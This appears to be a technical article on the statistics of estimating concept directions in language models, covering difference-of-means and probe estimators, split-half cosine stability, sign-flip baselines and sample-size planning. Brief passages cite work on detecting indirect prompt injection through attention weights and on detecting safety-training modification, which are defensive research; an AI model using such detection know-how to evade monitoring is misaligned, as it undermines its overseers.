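# Estimating concept directions from few examples: sample size, regularization and overfitting

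## What is being estimated, and what overfitting means here

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's internal state that researchers take to represent one concept, such as honesty or refusal. They use it to detect the concept by measuring how far the state lies along the vector, and to steer the model by adding the vector to the state while the model generates text. They estimate it from labelled examples, often a few hundred, in a space of several thousand dimensions. Part of any estimate therefore reflects accidental features of the particular examples, and a different few hundred would give a somewhat different vector.

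### Activations and contrast pairs

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a stack of layers to compute a vector for each token. Each layer reads from a shared running sum, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. An activation is the value of that sum at one layer and one token position, and p is its number of dimensions. In Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight chat model from Meta, p is 4,096, and there are 32 layers to choose from.

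The labelled examples often come as contrast pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in whether they show the concept. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built theirs from multiple-choice questions. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrates the format with a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. The concept is a preference for immediate reward, so the positive prompt ends with the letter of the 10-dollar option and the negative prompt with the other letter. The pair difference is the positive prompt's activation minus the negative prompt's, both taken at the letter's position. The subtraction removes most of the information about the question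 itself, such as its topic and wording.

### Two estimators

The simplest estimator is the difference of means. For n pairs with positive activations aᵢ⁺ and negative activations aᵢ⁻, it is

d = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻) = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two class means. Matching the same examples into different pairs would leave d unchanged. Shared questions matter for the noise: two unrelated sets of texts would also differ in topic by chance, and that difference would end up in d. An earlier steering method took the difference from a single pair of prompts. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise, and Braun used 250 per vector.

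The other estimator is a probe, a linear classifier trained on activations. With examples xᵢ and labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, logistic regression looks for the weight vector w and intercept b that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this form after rescaling each coordinate to unit variance. Here n is the number of single examples, so 250 pairs give n = 500. The last term, the L2 or ridge penalty, is proportional to the squared length of the weight vector, and the researcher chooses its strength λ. *RAPTOR* then converts the weights back to the original coordinates and divides the resulting vector by its length to get the concept direction.

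The mean of a sample of activations is their coordinate-by-coordinate average. The covariance is a p × p matrix whose diagonal entries are the variances of each coordinate and whose other entries measure how much each pair of coordinates varies together. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, with a cosine that is typically about ±0.016.

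A probe trained on 250 pairs has only 500 examples for fitting 4,096 weights and an intercept. The covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but 250 pair differences vary around their mean in at most 249 directions. Gao and colleagues treat probing as a problem where the number of dimensions, p, is usually comparable to or larger than the number of examples, n.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions even with unlimited data. If both classes are Gaussian with a common covariance Σ, logistic regression converges to the direction Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), which matches the difference of means only in special cases. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains the difference with a two-dimensional example. Truth lies along one direction, and a second feature that varies independently of truth lies along another direction that isn't orthogonal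 to the first. The best classifier tilts away from the truth direction to reduce the second feature's effect on its scores. The difference of means stays on the truth direction because the second feature has the same mean in both classes and cancels out.

The size of the gap depends on the concept and the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the two estimators layer by layer. It reports mean cosines of 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, the mean is 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the classes overlap more. The paper attributes the drop to the classifier's direction rotating to improve accuracy. That is plausible, but sampling noise in either vector would also lower the cosine, and we can't distinguish the two causes from the cosine alone.

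### Variance, bias and use

In machine learning, overfitting usually means that a classifier does better on its training data than on new data. For a concept direction, it is more useful to apply the term to the vector itself. An estimate overfits to the extent that its direction comes from chance features of the sample. The difference of means can overfit in this sense too, even though computing it involves no training. Judging a direction then involves three questions, which papers on probing and steering often treat as one.

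Variance is how much the estimated direction would change with a new sample, and more data reduces it. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied directions that separate examples of a concept from random reference examples. They kept the concept examples fixed, redrew N random ones, and found that the variance of the vector falls roughly as 1/N for both logistic regression and the difference of means. A fresh set of concept examples would add variance that this result leaves out. Because of such variance, a common score for a concept's influence on a classifier's output may be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, where 0.5 means no consistent influence.

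An estimate is biased if its average over many samples does not point at the concept, and more data of the same kind does not correct this. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations at the answer position always separate by letter, A from B, whatever the behaviour in question. If the positive answer were B in every pair, the difference of means would include the difference between the letters, however many pairs were used. Marks and Tegmark give a real example. They trained probes on text that was neither true nor false, labelled by whether its last token was likely or unlikely. These probes classified truth accurately on statements about the meaning of Spanish words, where probability and truth correlate at 0.95, but did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative. Bias is also harder to measure than variance, since nobody has the true vector for a concept such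 as honesty to compare with. Researchers have to infer it from changes of dataset and from interventions.

How well a direction works depends on whether it is used for detection or steering. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a continuous family of directions that runs from a covariance-adjusted classifier to the plain difference of means, and tested it in three models. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, and compared steering effects with side effects on neutral text held equal. The best detectors reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked better with directions nearer the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means, but for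 sentiment it steered about as well (99 to 111%).

Marks and Tegmark had found a similar difference in LLaMA-2-13B. They trained probes on statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to the model's activations on false statements about Spanish words. A score of 0 means the model's answers did not change, and 1 means it labeled the false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. The logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77, though the two classified these statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58 respectively.

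A direction may also carry information without visibly affecting behaviour. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a direction with a probe score of 0.632 predicted the label significantly better than chance, yet removing it from the activations changed nothing. Removing a direction that scored 0.710 also changed nothing, while removing one that scored 0.778 cut the behaviour by 4.8 percentage points. Three directions are too few to locate a threshold, but they show that statistical significance is weak evidence that a direction will work as a steering vector. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also found that steering along a probe direction for the propagation of reasoning errors had no more effect than steering along random directions. However, two of its three types of example had error rates near zero from the start, so an effect on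 those could show only as an increase.

A method that does well on one question won't necessarily do well on the others. Gao and colleagues found that the difference of means gave more stable directions than their tuned probe, on average across layers, but was about 7 percentage points less accurate.

### A perfect score from a noisy direction

A two-dimensional example shows why training accuracy is weak evidence that an estimated direction is correct. The horizontal coordinate of each activation represents the concept and is +1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one. The vertical coordinate is noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.5 in both classes. The correct direction is therefore (1, 0).

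Now suppose we draw two examples of each class, and the positives are (1, 2) and (1, 3) and the negatives are (−1, −2) and (−1, −3). By chance, both positives lie high and both negatives low. With four examples, the vertical coordinate alone separates the classes in one sample out of three. Logistic regression with a negligible penalty then tends toward the direction (1, 2), which leaves the widest gap between the classes.

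| Direction | Cosine with the concept | Accuracy on the four training examples | Expected accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct direction, (1, 0) | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Probe, (1, 2) | 0.45 | 100% | 58% |
| Difference of means, (2, 5) | 0.37 | 100% | 56% |

Four fifths of the probe's squared length is noise. If the signs of the vertical values had been reversed, the probe would have been (1, −2), again with a perfect training score, and the cosine between the two probes would have been −0.6. The difference of means does slightly worse here, so the problem is not specific to logistic regression. Both estimators would reach the correct direction in this example with enough data, so their error is entirely due to variance. In thousands of dimensions, accidental separations like this no longer depend on luck, for reasons covered in the discussion of separability.

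Testing on held-out examples readily exposes a noisy estimate of the direction in two dimensions, but it may not in 4,096. Suppose that within each class every coordinate varies independently with variance 1, that the true means lie 5 units apart, and that the direction is estimated as the difference of means from 250 unpaired examples per class. Sampling noise adds about 2 × 4,096/250 = 32.8 to the squared length of the estimate, and the signal contributes 25. The cosine with the true direction is then about √(25/57.8) = 0.66, and more than half of the squared length is noise, yet accuracy on new examples is still about 95%. These figures are only illustrative, because real activations have far less even variances, but the mechanism is general. The signal adds up along a single axis, while the noise in the estimated direction is independent of the noise in each new example, so their combined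 effect largely averages out across coordinates.

### Why the direction matters more than the accuracy

A classifier's accuracy depends only on which side of a boundary each example falls. Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α the strength, so every component of v is added to the activation. In the small case, the probe direction must move a negative example by (2, 4) to take it from −1 to +1 along the concept axis, which is twice as far along the noise axis as along the concept axis. In the high-dimensional case, adding the estimated difference of means moves an activation 5 units along the concept and about 5.7 units in unrelated directions. Increasing the strength can compensate only up to a point, because Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers degrade the quality of the text. The total displacement is therefore limited, and part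 of it is noise.

Even without sampling noise, a probe can classify correctly and still be the wrong direction for steering. Weight on a coordinate that barely varies between examples hardly changes any score, but steering shifts that coordinate by the full weight. Sadeghi and Becker make this distinction exact using an older result from neuroimaging. A probe's weights w are a filter for reading the concept, and multiplying the covariance of the activations by w gives the pattern of how the activations differ when the concept is present. For the ideal linear classifier, when the classes have the same covariance, this pattern points along the difference of means.

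Checking the steering with the probe that supplied the direction also does not help. Gao and colleagues set α so that the probe's probability reaches an extreme target, and report a success rate of 1.000 on each of four datasets. In the small example, the direction (1, 2) would pass the same test, because moving along w always raises w·x. Gao and colleagues recognise this limit and also have a language model judge the generated text.

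Comparisons between vectors have a similar weakness. Panickssery and colleagues use cosine similarity to test whether a behaviour has the same direction at different layers, or before and after chat training. Noise in the estimates lowers these cosines. If we make the simplifying assumption that the noise in two independent estimates is at right angles, a formula from Gao and colleagues gives the cosine between them as the square of each one's cosine with the true direction. Two estimates that each have a cosine of 0.66 with the true direction, as in the example above, would therefore have a cosine of only about 0.43 with each other, even if the underlying direction were identical. A researcher who found 0.43 between a base model and its chat version might conclude that training had moved the concept, when two samples from a single model would have given the same number.

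## Measuring how much a direction changes between samples

The cosine of 0.43 between two samples from a single model comes from a simple description of sampling noise. A researcher can also use that description in reverse, to infer from the agreement between two estimates how far each probably is from its target. This works only if the two samples share no examples, or if the calculation accounts for the ones they share.

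### Signal plus noise

Suppose that each pair difference Δᵢ is the sum of a true mean δ, which is the same for every pair, and a noise term εᵢ that averages to zero over all pairs of that kind. "True" has a narrow meaning here. It is the vector that the difference of means would approach with unlimited data from the same source, and it may still be the wrong vector for the concept. The total variance T is the average squared length of the noise, or equivalently the sum of the variances of all p coordinates. Averaging n independent pairs divides it by n:

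d = δ + ε̄, where ‖ε̄‖² ≈ T/n

The noise ratio r = T/‖δ‖² compares the noise in one pair difference with the signal. In a space with many dimensions the averaged noise lies almost at a right angle to δ, so d is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with sides ‖δ‖ and √(T/n). Its cosine with the true mean is therefore

cos(d, δ) ≈ 1/√(1 + r/n)

For two disjoint samples of n pairs, the noise terms are also nearly at right angles to each other. The dot product of the two estimates is then about ‖δ‖², and each estimate has a squared length of about ‖δ‖²(1 + r/n), which gives

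cos(d₁, d₂) ≈ 1/(1 + r/n)

If r is 100, the noise in a single pair difference is ten times as long as the signal. One pair difference then has a cosine of 0.10 with the true mean, and two pair differences have a cosine of 0.01 with each other. The average of 100 pairs has a cosine of 0.71 with the true mean and 0.50 with the average of another 100 pairs. For unpaired examples, T is the sum of the total variances of the two classes and n is the number of examples per class. The earlier illustration with 250 unpaired examples per class has r = 328, which gives the cosines of 0.66 and 0.43.

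Both formulas assume that the noise spreads over many directions. The effective dimension, k = (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²), measures how widely it spreads. Here Σ is the covariance matrix and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. If the variance is equal in 50 directions and zero in all others, k is 50, whatever the value of p. The cosine between two independent noise vectors averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√k. This is 0.03 when k is 1,000, which hardly matters. When k is 50 it is 0.14, and a single cosine between two samples will typically differ from the predicted 0.50 by about 0.1. The formulas also treat all noise as error in the direction, although variation along δ changes the length of the estimate more than its direction. If some pairs express the concept more strongly than others, the true cosine will be somewhat higher than predicted.

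Psychologists had the same problem with test scores. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) cites the rule from classical test theory that the correlation between an observed score and the unobservable true score is the square root of the test's reliability, which is the correlation between two equivalent measurements. The two cosine formulas above are related in the same way.

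### Four ways to draw the samples

The most direct method is to divide the N pairs at random into two halves, compute a direction from each, take the cosine between the two directions, and average over many random divisions. Each half has only N/2 pairs, so this average, c, understates how stable the direction from all N pairs is. The Spearman–Brown formula from test theory corrects for the smaller samples. It gives 2c/(1 + c) as the expected cosine between directions from two fresh samples of N pairs. The direction from all N pairs has a cosine of about √(2c/(1 + c)) with the true mean. For r = 100 and N = 100, c is 0.33, and these expressions recover 0.50 and 0.71.

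*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) applied this protocol to sentiment directions in four open-weight models. Each contrast pair consists of a pleased and an annoyed message about the same topic, with four pairs for each of 25 topics. The study used ten topics to choose a layer and split the other fifteen at random, 100 times, into groups of seven and eight topics (28 and 32 pairs). With final-token activations, the mean cosine between halves ranged across the models from 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. If the signal-plus-noise model holds, the directions from all 60 pairs have cosines of 0.92 to 0.96 with the true mean for English, but only 0.43 to 0.76 for Yoruba. Probes could still predict sentiment in Yoruba, with an accuracy of 0.625 (chance is 0.5) at the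 same layer in the model whose cosine was 0.10.

Other protocols reuse examples. In repeated subsampling, the researcher drops a random part of the data in each run and compares the resulting directions. Gao and colleagues drop 20% per run. A bootstrap resample draws N pairs with replacement from the original N, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all. A convergence curve compares directions from small subsets with the direction from the full data. Braun compares vectors from subsets of 15 to 150 pairs with a vector from 500 pairs that include those subsets.

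A pair that enters both samples contributes the same noise to both directions and pulls them together. If the samples have n₁ and n₂ pairs and share m of them, the shared noise adds mT/(n₁n₂) to the dot product, and the expected cosine is

(1 + rm/(n₁n₂)) / √((1 + r/n₁)(1 + r/n₂))

If two subsets each leave out a random 20% of the N pairs, each has 0.8N pairs and they share 0.64N on average. A bootstrap resample repeats some pairs and omits others, which doubles the squared length of the noise to about 2T/N. Two resamples share T/N of this. When a subset of n pairs is compared with the full set of N, m equals n and the formula becomes √((1 + r/N)/(1 + r/n)). In the table below, x stands for r/N.

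| Comparison | Expected cosine | r = 100, N = 100 | No signal at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction from N pairs and the true mean | 1/√(1 + x) | 0.71 | not defined |
| Two disjoint samples of N pairs each | 1/(1 + x) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two disjoint halves of N pairs | 1/(1 + 2x) | 0.33 | 0 |
| Two bootstrap resamples of N pairs | (1 + x)/(1 + 2x) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Two subsets that each drop a random 20% | (1 + x)/(1 + 1.25x) | 0.89 | 0.80 |
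| A random half of the pairs and all N | √((1 + x)/(1 + 2x)) | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The formulas for overlapping samples are derived here from the signal-plus-noise model, not taken from the literature, and they hold only for the difference of means. A probe's weights are not an average over examples, so probes trained on overlapping samples may not follow them.

The last column is the main reason for caution. Even with meaningless labels, two runs that each drop 20% of the data agree at 0.80, because they mostly contain the same examples. Scores therefore range only from 0.80 for pure noise to 1 for perfect stability. A score s from such runs corresponds to a cosine of about 5 − 4/s between disjoint samples of full size, so 0.95 becomes 0.79 and 0.90 becomes 0.56. Because this conversion also turns small errors in s into large ones, it is better to measure with disjoint halves.

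The bootstrap is a standard tool for measuring sampling error, but it fails here because it treats the full sample as the population. It takes the direction d from all N pairs as the true direction, so the noise already in d counts as signal. This is harmless for many statistics, but not for a cosine in thousands of dimensions, because noise can make up half or more of the squared length of d.

*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) compares a classifier's weight vectors across five training sets. The classifier detects malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads, and its weight vector has one entry for each attention head, a component that controls which earlier tokens the model draws on. To separate real differences from noise, the paper also reports the mean cosine between weight vectors fitted to two bootstrap resamples of the same set. This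 ranges from 0.77 to 0.99 across the sets, and the paper treats it as an upper bound on the similarity between vectors from different sets.

The bound is valid but loose. A bootstrap cosine of b corresponds to a cosine of about 2 − 1/b between disjoint samples of the same size, so the 0.80 for AgentDojo, a small set of tasks in which an AI agent uses tools, would become 0.75. Noise lowers the cosines between datasets further, because each direction comes from a resample, which doubles its noise, and the two resamples share no data. If both datasets were as noisy as AgentDojo and had identical true directions, the expected cosine would be about 0.60. These conversions are approximate because the classifier also divides each head's mean difference by its variance. They don't change the paper's main finding, which is that AgentDojo's weights have cosines of only 0.06 to 0.17 with those from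 the other datasets.

Resampling also cannot correct a score that was too high to begin with. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) chooses the direction that best separates 16 contrast pairs and measures its separation score on those same pairs. For harmful content in a small Llama model, the score was 8.37, above the entire 95% bootstrap interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Across 42 combinations of model and concept, the intervals had a median width of 3.36, and 26 of them included the threshold for passing the test.

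### What noise looks like

In a high-dimensional space, even a cosine as low as 0.2 might be strong evidence of a shared direction. The usual baseline is the cosine between random vectors, which in p dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√p, or 0.016 for p = 4,096. By that baseline, a cosine of 0.2 would be almost 13 standard deviations above zero.

This baseline is too low. Noise in activations is concentrated in the directions where activations vary most, so cosines between noise directions have a standard deviation of about 1/√k, where k is the effective dimension, rather than 1/√p. With k = 50, the standard deviation is 0.14, so a cosine of 0.2 could easily arise by chance. Estimating k directly from the sample covariance gives too low a value, because a small sample makes the variance look more concentrated than it is. For roughly Gaussian noise, the estimate of 1/k is too high by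 about 1/N, so with a true k of 400 and 100 pairs, the estimate of k would be about 80.

Randomly flipping the signs of the pair differences gives a baseline without an estimate of k. For each pair, the researcher tosses a fair coin and, on heads, swaps the positive and negative members, which multiplies the difference by −1. The researcher then repeats the complete measurement, including the random splits and the averaging, on perhaps 1,000 datasets altered this way. The flips remove any consistent difference between the two sides but keep the real activations and their uneven variances. The fraction of altered datasets that score at least as high as the real one is a p-value for the null hypothesis that the pairs share no direction.

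The sign-flipped data must go through the same protocol as the real data, because overlap between samples raises the null values. These centre on 0 for disjoint halves, 0.50 for two bootstrap resamples, and 0.80 for runs that each drop 20% of the data. If a researcher compares a score from overlapping samples with zero, or with the 0.016 typical of random vectors, even a direction fitted to noise will appear significantly stable.

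However, any consistent difference between positives and negatives will produce a small p-value, including a difference in answer letters or length. A small p-value also doesn't mean that the direction is precise. With enough pairs, and noise spread over enough directions, even a cosine of 0.1 between halves can be far outside the null distribution.

### Scores that hide instability

Some researchers, including Gao and colleagues, average the absolute values of the cosines. This makes sense when the sign of a direction is arbitrary, as it is for a principal component, the direction of greatest variance in data without labels. With labelled pairs, the sign matters because adding d should produce more of the concept and subtracting it should produce less. If 20 runs return the same vector but ten of them return it with the opposite sign, the mean absolute cosine is 1 because all the vectors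 lie on the same axis, even though half of them would steer the wrong way. The mean signed cosine is −0.05, which reflects the disagreement in sign.

Taking absolute values also makes noise look like agreement, because negative cosines no longer cancel positive ones. This matters most for weak directions. When Said and colleagues repeated their analysis of Yoruba in one model with different selection and evaluation topics, the mean cosine between halves ranged from −0.117 to 0.275. A negative mean is a clear sign that the samples did not determine a direction, and it cannot appear when absolute values are averaged.

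Another common measure, which Wenkmann and Garreau use, is the variance of the weight vector, summed over its coordinates. This is a reasonable measure of how much the raw vector moves, but it depends on the vector's length. Halving every weight in every run divides the summed variance by four without changing any direction. A stronger L2 penalty shrinks the weights, so it can lower the variance without making the directions more consistent. The same problem arises for the difference of means when comparing layers or models whose activations have different scales.

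Dividing each vector by its length before computing the variance removes the problem. For K unit vectors, the summed variance (with K − 1 in the denominator) is exactly one minus their mean pairwise cosine, so the choice between the two measures is a matter of preference.

### Resampling whole groups

All the formulas so far assume that pairs are independent, but in practice they often aren't. A researcher may fill each of ten templates with ten different names, or record many sentences from a few speakers. Pairs from one template share its wording, so any effect of that wording on the model recurs in all of them.

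The noise then has two parts. Let B be the variance between group averages and W the variance within groups, with T = B + W. For G groups of m pairs each, the squared length of the noise in the difference of means is

B/G + W/(Gm)

More pairs per group reduce only the second term. Suppose 100 pairs come from ten templates, with r = 100 as before, and 30% of the total variance lies between templates. In units of the squared signal length, the noise is 30/10 + 70/100 = 3.7, compared with 1 for independent pairs. The cosine with the true mean falls from 0.71 to 0.46, and the cosine between estimates from two fresh sets of ten templates falls from 0.50 to 0.21.

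A careless split hides all of this. If each half receives five pairs from every template, both halves have the same template noise, and their cosine is about 0.74. If each half receives five whole templates, the cosine is 0.12. Correcting for size gives an estimate of 0.85 for the cosine between fresh samples in the first case and 0.21, the correct value, in the second. The first estimate is too high because the halves share template noise, even though neither split puts any example in both halves.

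If a new sample would contain new topics or patients, researchers should therefore keep all the data from each topic or patient together. Said and colleagues keep all four pairs on a topic in the same half. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, presented each of 768 patient descriptions in up to 180 configurations, and put all of a patient's activations into the same fold when they tested their probes. Treating the activations as independent would have put the sample size above 100,000. The same rule applies to the bootstrap. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole groups of vocabulary, with all the paired conditions in each group, so its intervals describe variation between vocabularies.

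Two ways of grouping samples, such as by topic and by writer, sometimes coincide. In Said and colleagues' dataset, three native writers per language each covered a separate block of topics, so a difference between two sets of topics might be a difference between writers. They could not test the directions on new writers because the records were incomplete.

Translations and paraphrases should be grouped with the sentence they came from. Said and colleagues compared directions from native Hausa and Yoruba texts with directions from the same texts after translation into English and back, and found a median cosine of 0.76. All fifteen comparisons exceeded the cosine expected for them if the true directions were identical and the noise independent. This excess is expected when two datasets share their source sentences, so it cannot count as independent confirmation of the direction.

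### Emotions and speakers in a speech model

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) shows how much the grouping can change a conclusion. It studies spoken emotion in Moshi, an open speech model that processes and produces speech at the same time. The recordings are of ten English speakers using angry, happy, sad, surprised and neutral voices, with 800 clips per emotion. The direction for each emotion is the mean activation over its clips minus the mean over neutral clips.

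When Kuli built all the directions from all ten speakers, the cosines between different emotions were very high. To judge the size of these cosines, Kuli then built each direction from one half of the speakers and compared it with directions from the other half. The cosines between different emotions fell by about a third. Kuli attributes the drop to speaker identity. But subtracting neutral recordings should already remove much of each speaker's ordinary voice, so part of the drop may instead come from how individual speakers depart from neutral, and from sampling noise in the shared neutral clips.

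The comparison across speakers also includes the cosine between directions for the same emotion. "Angry" had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with "surprise". "Happy" had 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with "surprise". Because the cosine of "angry" with itself is only 0.65, its cosine of 0.60 with "surprise" suggests that the two underlying directions are nearly the same, although 0.60 alone might suggest that they are related but distinct. If the direction for surprise is as reproducible as the one for anger, dividing 0.60 by 0.65 gives an underlying cosine of about 0.92. Sadness had a cosine with itself that was 0.58 higher than its cosine with any other emotion.

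Steering followed the same pattern. A separate classifier scored the emotion in the generated speech. Steering toward anger gave an average probability of 0.33 for happy and 0.18 for angry, and steering toward surprise gave 0.46 for happy and 0.14 for surprise. Only steering toward sadness reached the probability that the classifier gave to real recordings of the same emotion. Yet a probe at layer 24 distinguished angry from surprised clips with 0.875 accuracy on held-out speakers. The activations therefore contain the distinction, but subtracting a common neutral mean from each emotion largely fails to isolate it.

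Kuli gives no interval for the differences of 0.05 and 0.01 between the cosines, and either could change if the ten speakers were divided differently. There are 126 ways to divide them into two groups of five. All the directions are also computed by subtracting a neutral mean, which by itself makes them similar. If the angry, surprised and neutral means were equally far from one another, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two emotion directions would have a cosine of 0.5. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline for comparing concepts that share a reference class.

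### A recommended protocol

The following procedure uses disjoint groups throughout. It is closest to the one of Said and colleagues, with the sign-flip baseline added.

1. Decide what a new sample would change, such as the templates, topics or speakers, and treat that as the group. Set some groups aside for choosing the layer and any other settings.
2. Divide the remaining groups at random into two halves of about equal size. Estimate the direction separately in each half, and repeat any rescaling or choice of penalty within the half.
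3. Compute the signed cosine between the two directions. Repeat for about 100 random divisions and average the results to get c.
4. Leave out one group at a time and recompute c, which gives a jackknife interval. The standard error is √(((G − 1)/G) Σ(c₍₋g₎ − c̄)²), where c₍₋g₎ is the value without group g and c̄ is the mean of these values.
5. Flip the signs of whole groups at random and repeat the measurement to obtain the null distribution.
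6. For a difference of means with c clearly above zero, convert c to 2c/(1 + c) for two fresh samples of full size, and take the square root for the cosine with the true mean.

Using separate groups to choose the layer matters because a search over 32 layers will favour one where the halves agree by chance. The search can also favour a layer where the halves agree on something other than the concept. Without a check on sentence length, Said and colleagues' rule would have selected an early layer for Yoruba in one model. Agreement at that layer was 0.943 on the selection topics, but the direction had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length.

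Step 4 is necessary because all 100 divisions reuse the same groups. Dividing the standard deviation across divisions by √100 measures only how precisely the researcher has averaged over them, and running more divisions improves that precision without adding any data. Bootstrapping the groups before splitting them works poorly because copies of one group can land in both halves, which then share noise again. The number of groups also limits how small the p-value in step 5 can be. Flipping every group at once leaves all cosines unchanged, so ten groups allow only 512 distinct flip patterns and a minimum p-value of about 0.002.

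To compare two concepts, or the same concept in two models, researchers should estimate each direction from a different half of the groups. If c₁ and c₂ are the directions' split-half cosines, dividing the observed cosine by √(c₁c₂) estimates the cosine between the true means. This estimate is erratic when c₁ or c₂ is near zero, and it can exceed 1, so it is best reported with the three cosines used to calculate it. In the earlier example of a base model and its chat version, the observed cosine of 0.43 would be divided by a self-agreement of 0.43, giving 1, and the apparent change would disappear.

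Researchers who publish a stability figure should also report the estimator, the layer and how they chose it, the numbers of pairs and groups in each half, whether the cosines are signed, the interval, and the null distribution. For a difference of means, a complete report could be this short: "We randomly split 100 pairs from 20 templates into halves of ten templates each, 100 times. The mean signed cosine between halves was 0.33, which implies a cosine of 0.50 between estimates from fresh samples of 20 templates, and 0.71 between such an estimate and the true mean." The jackknife interval and sign-flip null would appear alongside the 0.33.

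## How many examples a difference of means needs

Splitting the data shows how precise a direction is once the examples exist. Before collecting the full set, a researcher can use the same signal-plus-noise model to calculate how many pairs are needed. The only unknown is the noise ratio r, and a small pilot sample usually gives a rough value.

### Choosing a target

The difference of means from n independent pairs has a cosine of about 1/√(1 + r/n) with the true mean. Setting this equal to a target c and solving for n gives

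n = r · c²/(1 − c²)

| Target cosine with the true mean | Pairs needed | Pairs needed if r = 30 | Unrelated movement per unit of concept | Cosine between two fresh estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.8r | 53 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 4.3r | 128 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 9.3r | 278 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 49r | 1,478 | 0.14 | 0.98 |

The fourth column applies to steering. When a researcher adds the estimated vector to an activation, each unit of movement along the true mean comes with √(r/n) units of movement in unrelated directions.

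The cosine to aim for depends on how the direction will be used. Detection can work with a poor direction, as the earlier illustration with a cosine of 0.66 showed, but steering adds all of the direction's noise to the activation. Comparing directions between models or concepts is the most demanding use, because both estimates contain noise. Raising the cosine from 0.95 to 0.99 takes more than five times as many pairs, so for comparisons it is usually more efficient to stop near 0.95 and divide out the effect of the remaining noise with the split-half correction.

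### Estimating r from a pilot

Suppose a researcher has n₀ pilot pairs, perhaps 50, with pair differences Δᵢ and mean d. The sample estimate of the total variance is

T̂ = (1/(n₀ − 1)) Σᵢ ‖Δᵢ − d‖²

It is tempting to divide T̂ by ‖d‖², but d contains noise of its own, which adds about T/n₀ to its squared length. The corrected estimate subtracts that noise first:

r̂ = T̂ / (‖d‖² − T̂/n₀)

The denominator is exactly the average dot product between the differences of two distinct pairs. The noise in distinct pairs is independent, so it cancels on average and leaves only the signal.

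The correction matters most when the signal is weak. If r is 100 and the true mean has length 1, the mean of 50 pilot pairs has a squared length of about 3, of which 2 is noise. Without the correction, the researcher would estimate r as 33 and collect 309 pairs for a target of 0.95. The resulting direction would have a cosine of about 0.87, because reaching the target takes 926 pairs. The uncorrected ratio can hardly exceed n₀, whatever the data. If the labels are meaningless, there is no direction to find, but 50 pairs still give a ratio near 50, and the researcher would conclude that 463 pairs are enough.

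The corrected value is still rough. Noise in the pair differences gives the denominator a standard error of about √2·r/(n₀√k) as a fraction of the true squared length, where k is the effective dimension. For r = 100, k = 100 and 50 pairs, this is 0.28. If the denominator is off by one standard error, r̂ will be 78 or 139, and the recommended n will be about 720 or 1,290. At r = 400, with the same k and number of pairs, the standard error would be larger than the true squared length, and the denominator could easily be negative. A denominator near zero means that the pilot data do not reveal a consistent direction, so they can't be used to choose a sample size. Doubling the pilot halves the standard error, and planning for the upper end of the range of n is safer than planning for the middle.

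Pilot pairs can count toward the final sample. But if the researcher also used them to choose a layer, r̂ at that layer will tend to be too low. After collecting the full sample, the researcher can check the plan by splitting the sample in half and comparing the means of the two halves. If the full-sample mean has a cosine of 0.95 with the true mean, the cosine between the halves will average about 0.82. For a cosine of 0.90, it will average about 0.68.

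### Why the number of dimensions does not appear

The number of dimensions, p, affects the error of the difference of means, d, only through the total variance, T. The error in each coordinate of d has a variance equal to that coordinate's variance divided by n, and the expected squared error of the whole vector is the sum of these error variances. Regression textbooks often recommend a minimum number of examples per fitted coefficient, but that rule has no basis for the difference of means. At ten examples per dimension, it would require about 41,000 examples for a model with 4,096 dimensions.

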